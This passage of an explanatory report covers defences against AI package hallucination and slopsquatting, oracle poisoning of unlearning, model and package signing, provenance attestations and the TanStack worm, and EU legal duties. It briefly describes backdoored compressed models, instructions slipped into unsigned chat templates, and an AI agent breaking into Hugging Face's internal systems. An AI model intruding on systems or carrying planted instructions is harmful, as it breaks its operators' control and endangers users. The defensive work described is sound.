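- **Self-checking:** They asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it said no, it had to answer again, up to five times.
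- **Fine-tuning:** They removed the hallucinated names from the models' earlier answers and trained the models on the 560,000 valid answers that remained.

| Defence | Hallucination rate, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Hallucination rate, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

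Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, DeepSeek's share of correct first attempts fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few developers would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek's in return for fewer invented packages. Self-checking does not change the model's weights, but it barely helped CodeLlama, which labels almost any package name valid.

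A larger comparison also found retrieval useful but unreliable. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire and colleagues tested seven defences on eight small models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, more than any other method. But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, with an average increase of 12.7 percentage points. For Gemma 3 1B, the JavaScript rate rose from 34% to 61%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm search index or its settings, so it is worth testing retrieval separately for each language.

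Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, adds almost no overhead. It lowered the average hallucination rate to 25.6%, the same as self-checking. It also did best on a measure of whether the recommended packages suited the task, although the researchers didn't include retrieval in that comparison. The measure matters because a model can reduce its hallucination rate by recommending hardly any packages. However, greedy decoding raised the smallest DeepSeek model's hallucination rate in all four languages.

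These defences did much worse when the prompt named a nonexistent package. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but even the best method for each combination left 11% to 87% of package mentions hallucinated.

Developers can also build checks into the software around a model. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them. For coding agents, Spira and colleagues suggest triggering their forced search whenever the user's request contains a word such as "install" or "clone". The search adds a step to every installation.

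### Adaptive unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage to programming ability. Their method, adaptive unlearning, concentrates on the few tokens that make up package names:

1. The model answers programming questions that tend to produce invented names.
2. A script looks up each package the model recommends in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
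3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely.
4. When a question has stopped producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. This discourages the model from merely memorising answers to particular questions.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to write the real names, and $L_{\text{invented}}$ falls as it becomes less likely to write the invented ones. $L_{\text{other}}$ penalizes changes in how the model writes the rest of the text, such as code and punctuation. An early version without $L_{\text{other}}$ badly damaged the model's ability to program.

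The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek models. In the smaller one, with 7 billion weights, the hallucination rate fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on four programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In the larger one, with 16 billion weights, the hallucination rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the programming score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. Both results are far better than the earlier trade-off, in which DeepSeek Coder lost half its score.

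However, the researchers trained the models on only 20 questions and tested them on 40 rewordings of them. This shows that the improvement holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to new subjects. A slopsquatter can target any subject programmers ask about, so a company would have to repeat the training on a much wider range of questions.

Both kinds of training also require access to the model's weights, so a developer who uses a commercial model has to wait for the company that runs it to do the training.

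### When the attacker registers the name first

Defences based on training and retrieval both need to tell real packages from invented ones, and the package registry is the obvious source for this. An attacker can corrupt that source by registering an invented name before the defence consults it.

Adaptive unlearning can make a model more likely to recommend malware if an attacker has already published it under a name the model often invents. The developer's copy of PyPI's index then includes the attacker's package, so the script labels the name as real and training reinforces it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and warns that nothing in the training process would reveal it.

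Retrieval has the same weakness if it draws on the whole registry. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Spracklen as saying that once an attacker publishes a package, "now that package is on the master list".

Bad labels would currently affect few names, since Churilov found that people registered only about 1% of the invented names in six months. But an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most, so even a few bad labels could do a lot of harm.

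One remedy is to check the copy of the registry for malicious packages before training. Another is to use only packages with a good reputation. Spracklen and colleagues' retrieval system drew on the 20,000 most popular packages, a list onto which it would be hard to get new malware. But that leaves out more than 800,000 other packages on PyPI, including many for the unfamiliar subjects on which models invent the most names.

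### Controls at installation

A company can instead assume that some invented names will get through, and then limit the harm they can do. Spracklen and colleagues recommend recording package fingerprints, having a person check every new package, and keeping approved packages in an internal registry. Installers and operating systems offer further controls.

| Control | What it blocks | Main cost |
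|---|---|---|
| Approved list or internal registry | Downloads of packages that nobody has approved | Reviewing every new package |
| Lockfile | Packages added without a recorded change | Reviewing changes to the file |
| Waiting period | Downloads of very recent releases | Late bug fixes and security updates |
| Disabled install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Approving honest packages that need scripts |
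| Isolated environment | Access to passwords and files elsewhere on the machine | Setting up the environment and giving it what the work needs |

An approved list offers the strongest protection against slopsquatting because it blocks every package that nobody has approved, including malware that hasn't been detected. This protection fails if the installer falls back to the public registry when a name is missing from the internal one. It also depends on the reviewers of new packages, who may be under pressure to approve whatever a colleague's project needs.

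A lockfile records the exact version and fingerprint of every package in a project. A build server that installs only from this file will not fetch a new package just because its name appeared in a model's output. But if a developer or coding agent runs `npm install` with an invented name that an attacker owns, npm adds the malicious package to the lockfile. Every other machine that builds the project from that lockfile then installs the same malware. The new package is visible in the lockfile, but this helps only if somebody reads the change.

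Some installers can also refuse releases younger than a chosen age. pnpm and uv, for example, have settings for this. The delay gives other people time to find the malware. As an illustration, suppose a malicious release has a 30% chance of being caught on any given day. The chance that it is still available after a week is

$$0.7^7 \approx 8\%$$

If the daily chance is only 2%, the figure is about 87%. Compromised releases of popular packages are usually caught within days, but a slopsquatted package with two or three installs a day may attract less attention. The attacker can also publish the package well before most victims ask their questions, so the delay hinders the attacker little.

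Blocking install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, would have stopped `unused-imports`. But a model that invents a package usually also writes code that imports it, so malware in the package's main code would still run when the developer starts the program.

Isolation limits the damage even after the malware runs, as it does with poisoned models. But a coding agent needs access to the project's files, so malware could change the project and spread to other people when the developer publishes it.

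### Blocking names at the registry

A registry can stop attackers from publishing under invented names, which protects even developers who have taken no precautions.

PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats minor variations as the same name, so nobody can register `scikit_learn` as a separate package from `scikit-learn`. Even so, 41 names on the original list that Churilov sent to PyPI's security team, roughly a third of its Python names, remained open to registration. The team didn't say which ones, and Churilov has since removed 33 Python names from his list, mostly because they came from correct import lines, so it is unknown how many of the remaining names are open.

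For npm, the security company Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 names on the original list. Churilov had tried to report them to npm directly, but its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent them to an unsuitable bug-bounty programme. A registry that wants to block invented names needs a better way to receive reports of them.

npm's placeholders for removed malware also stop another attacker from reusing a name. But this protection comes only after somebody has found the malware, so it doesn't help the first victims.

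Registries can't block every name a model might invent, but they could remove a useful share of the risk by blocking the unregistered names that several models invent. There are far fewer of these shared names, and they come up most often. A registry would need to search for them again as new models come out.

Permanently banning invented package names stops honest developers from using some good ones. A registry could reduce this problem by reserving the names instead, and releasing one when a developer shows that they have a genuine package to publish.

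## Signatures, provenance records and legal duties

Reserving a hallucinated package name keeps attackers from publishing under it, while a signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

### How signing works

To sign a file, the publisher first computes its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The publisher then uses a private key, which nobody else has, to produce a signature for that hash. A user checks the signature in three steps:

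1. Compute the hash of the downloaded file.
2. Use the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature matches the hash.
3. Confirm that the key belongs to the publisher the user expected.

Without the last step, an attacker could replace both the file and the signature, and the check would still pass.

Publishers can lose the private keys they use for signing, and attackers can steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate that names the signer's account or automated build process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, describes how users check that the signer has the identity they expect and that the expected service confirmed that identity.

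### Signing a whole model

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool hashes every file in a model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. If a listed file later changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

This method is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented on behalf of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). According to OpenSSF, the specification works with models of any format or size, and with ordinary keys and certificates as well as Sigstore.

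A signature protects only what the publisher signs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings around them. An attacker can then add an instruction to the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent this, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

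Adoption is further along in catalogues run by large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the specification. A missing signature is not a reason to suspect a model on Hugging Face.

Signing more models would also help users check their files after a break-in at a hub. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

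### Compressed copies

The original developer's signature doesn't cover a compressed GGUF copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored file just as validly.

A user could instead repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which had GGUF weights. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly.

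That result is less bad than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, one of the details the researchers required. They also tried to reproduce files from four repositories that had disclosed their inputs. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the common four-bit files. When they added two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested came out identical on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. One detail was a compiler setting that affects rounding. The other, needed only for some models, was the level of precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor.

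Fixing the compiler setting gave the same output on every machine tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. Publishers could therefore make their files checkable with little loss in quality. But the check verifies only the compression, so it wouldn't expose original weights designed to make the model misbehave once compressed.

### Provenance for packages

npm and PyPI support provenance attestations, signed records of who built a file, from what source and by what process. They usually come from trusted publishing. The maintainer tells the registry which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow (an automated script that builds and releases it). When the workflow runs, GitHub or a similar service gives it a short-lived identity token. The registry checks the token against the maintainer's settings and accepts the upload, so there is no permanent publishing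 password to steal.

PyPI (2024) introduced attestations in November 2024, after dropping an older kind of signature. npm, which already supported provenance, added trusted publishing in July 2025, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) notes that maintainers no longer have to request provenance separately. Provenance remains unavailable for packages built from private repositories.

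Estimates of adoption range from 2% to 43%, depending on what researchers count:

- *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI and two other registries, and found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry.
- PyPI (2025) reported attestations on 17% of the files uploaded that year.
- Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found provenance on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages.

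Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, while the lower figures include the many packages that nobody has updated since attestations became available. A developer who mostly uses active projects will see attestations fairly often, but too many legitimate packages lack them for a company to refuse every package without one.

### What a valid signature shows

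A valid signature is good evidence that a file came from a particular account or workflow, but it is no evidence that the signer is honest. Its value depends on the attack:

| Attack | Would a signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altering an honest publisher's signed files | Yes |
| Taking over an abandoned publisher's name | Usually, if the user checks for the original signer |
| Impersonating a well-known publisher | Only if the user knows the real publisher's signing identity |
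| Publishing a poisoned model under the attacker's own name | No |
| Registering a hallucinated package name | No |

A slopsquatter can create a code repository, set up trusted publishing and get a genuine attestation that accurately names the repository. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) says provenance protects well against dependency confusion, because an impostor can't produce a record that points to the real package's source. This protection works when a company knows where its own package comes from, but a hallucinated package has no real source to compare with.

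### The worm with valid attestations

In May 2026 an attacker published malicious packages whose attestations were indistinguishable from those of the genuine releases. The packages belonged to TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools. SLSA, which maintains a set of security levels for building software, describes the attack:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with access to the real repository's resources.
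2. The code put malicious files in a cache, where workflows keep downloaded files for reuse.
3. TanStack's release workflow loaded those files. They read its identity token from memory and used the token to publish packages.

The attacker published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages on May 11. GitLab records that the releases stole credentials and that each package received two of them, a few minutes apart. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, by Grafana Labs, says the attack reached Grafana Labs the same day, although outside investigators found no tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

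The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2, although several reports said the attestations met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that produces authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another or accessing its signing secrets. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is convincing here because a service that kept the workflows' caches separate would have blocked the attacker's route into the release.

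Both workflow runs that published the malware ended in failure, because TanStack's tests found a problem after the packages were released. SLSA suggests an alert for any package that a failed run publishes, which could have exposed the attack within minutes.

Separating builds doesn't help if the attacker can write the release workflow. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a June 1 attack that used a Red Hat maintainer's compromised account. The attacker added a fake release workflow to temporary branches and published more than 30 packages with valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

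Checking the branch recorded in the signing certificate might have exposed the Red Hat packages. But a rule that raises an alert for every change in the certificate would be hard to use in practice. Santos-Grueiro found that such a rule flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, largely because many certificates include a branch or version tag that changes between releases.

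### A repository name that changed hands

Trusted publishing also had a flaw that let an attacker publish new versions of someone else's npm package by claiming an old repository name. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages.

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. At first, npm checked only the names of the owner and repository, not the number. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could create another with the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish. The release would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository.

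The flaw affected only maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but had never released a version from that repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm began checking the permanent number after the first successful release. Together, the exposed packages had just over a million downloads a month, so most were probably not widely used. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether criminals used it.

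Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026. On October 2, GitHub announced that an unused trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours. An attacker who claims a name within that time could still benefit, but forgotten setups no longer stay open for months.

### Comparing a release with earlier ones

Package installers can use provenance to look for releases made with stolen passwords, because these releases may lack the project's usual attestation. Since November 2025, users have been able to set the installer pnpm to refuse a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's.

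Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of them failed because of the same harmless security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand. The rule would also miss most attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a survey of npm malware records had any earlier evidence to compare. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence of their own.

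The rule has nothing to compare when a slopsquatter publishes a new package, because that package has no earlier releases.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts that went into a product. For ordinary software, these are mainly packages and their versions. The developer ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the list for a model can also include training datasets and the models it was built from. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, has a version for machine learning.

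Suppose a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on customer-service conversations and converts the result to GGUF. The new model's bill of materials could record the exact version of the original model, the dataset, the training software and the conversion tool. If somebody later finds a backdoor in the original, the company can search its records for every model built from it. Without these records, it would have to rely on people's memories and model cards, which often omit which models a model was built from.

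The developer writes the list of training data, so someone who uploads a poisoned model can leave out the poisoned examples and then sign the list. Even an honest developer may record only a dataset's name, which wouldn't reveal 250 malicious documents among millions of ordinary ones. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how to move towards tamper-proof records about models. Such records would prevent later changes, but the original entries could still be false.

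### Duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU. A manufacturer must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, don't make its product insecure. It must also keep a bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty began on September 11, 2026.

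The Act generally covers open-source software only if its developers supply it commercially. Hosting a package in an open repository doesn't by itself count as selling it. The law therefore puts much more pressure on companies that build a stranger's package into a product than on the registry or an unpaid maintainer.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. The summary describes the data only in broad terms, so it is unlikely to reveal a few poisoned documents.

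Most people who upload adapted models probably don't have these duties. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it for hiring systems until as late as December 2027.

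### Official guidance and hub terms

American and British agencies have published more practical advice, but it is voluntary. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to inspect and scan imported models in a separate, secure environment before running them in their main systems. Under the British government's code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, organisations that use poorly documented or poorly secured models should record why they chose them.

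Hugging Face, PyPI and npm forbid malware in their terms. This gives them grounds to remove it and close the account, but their users depend on how quickly they act. PyPI says it handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times don't include how long a malicious package was online before someone reported it.
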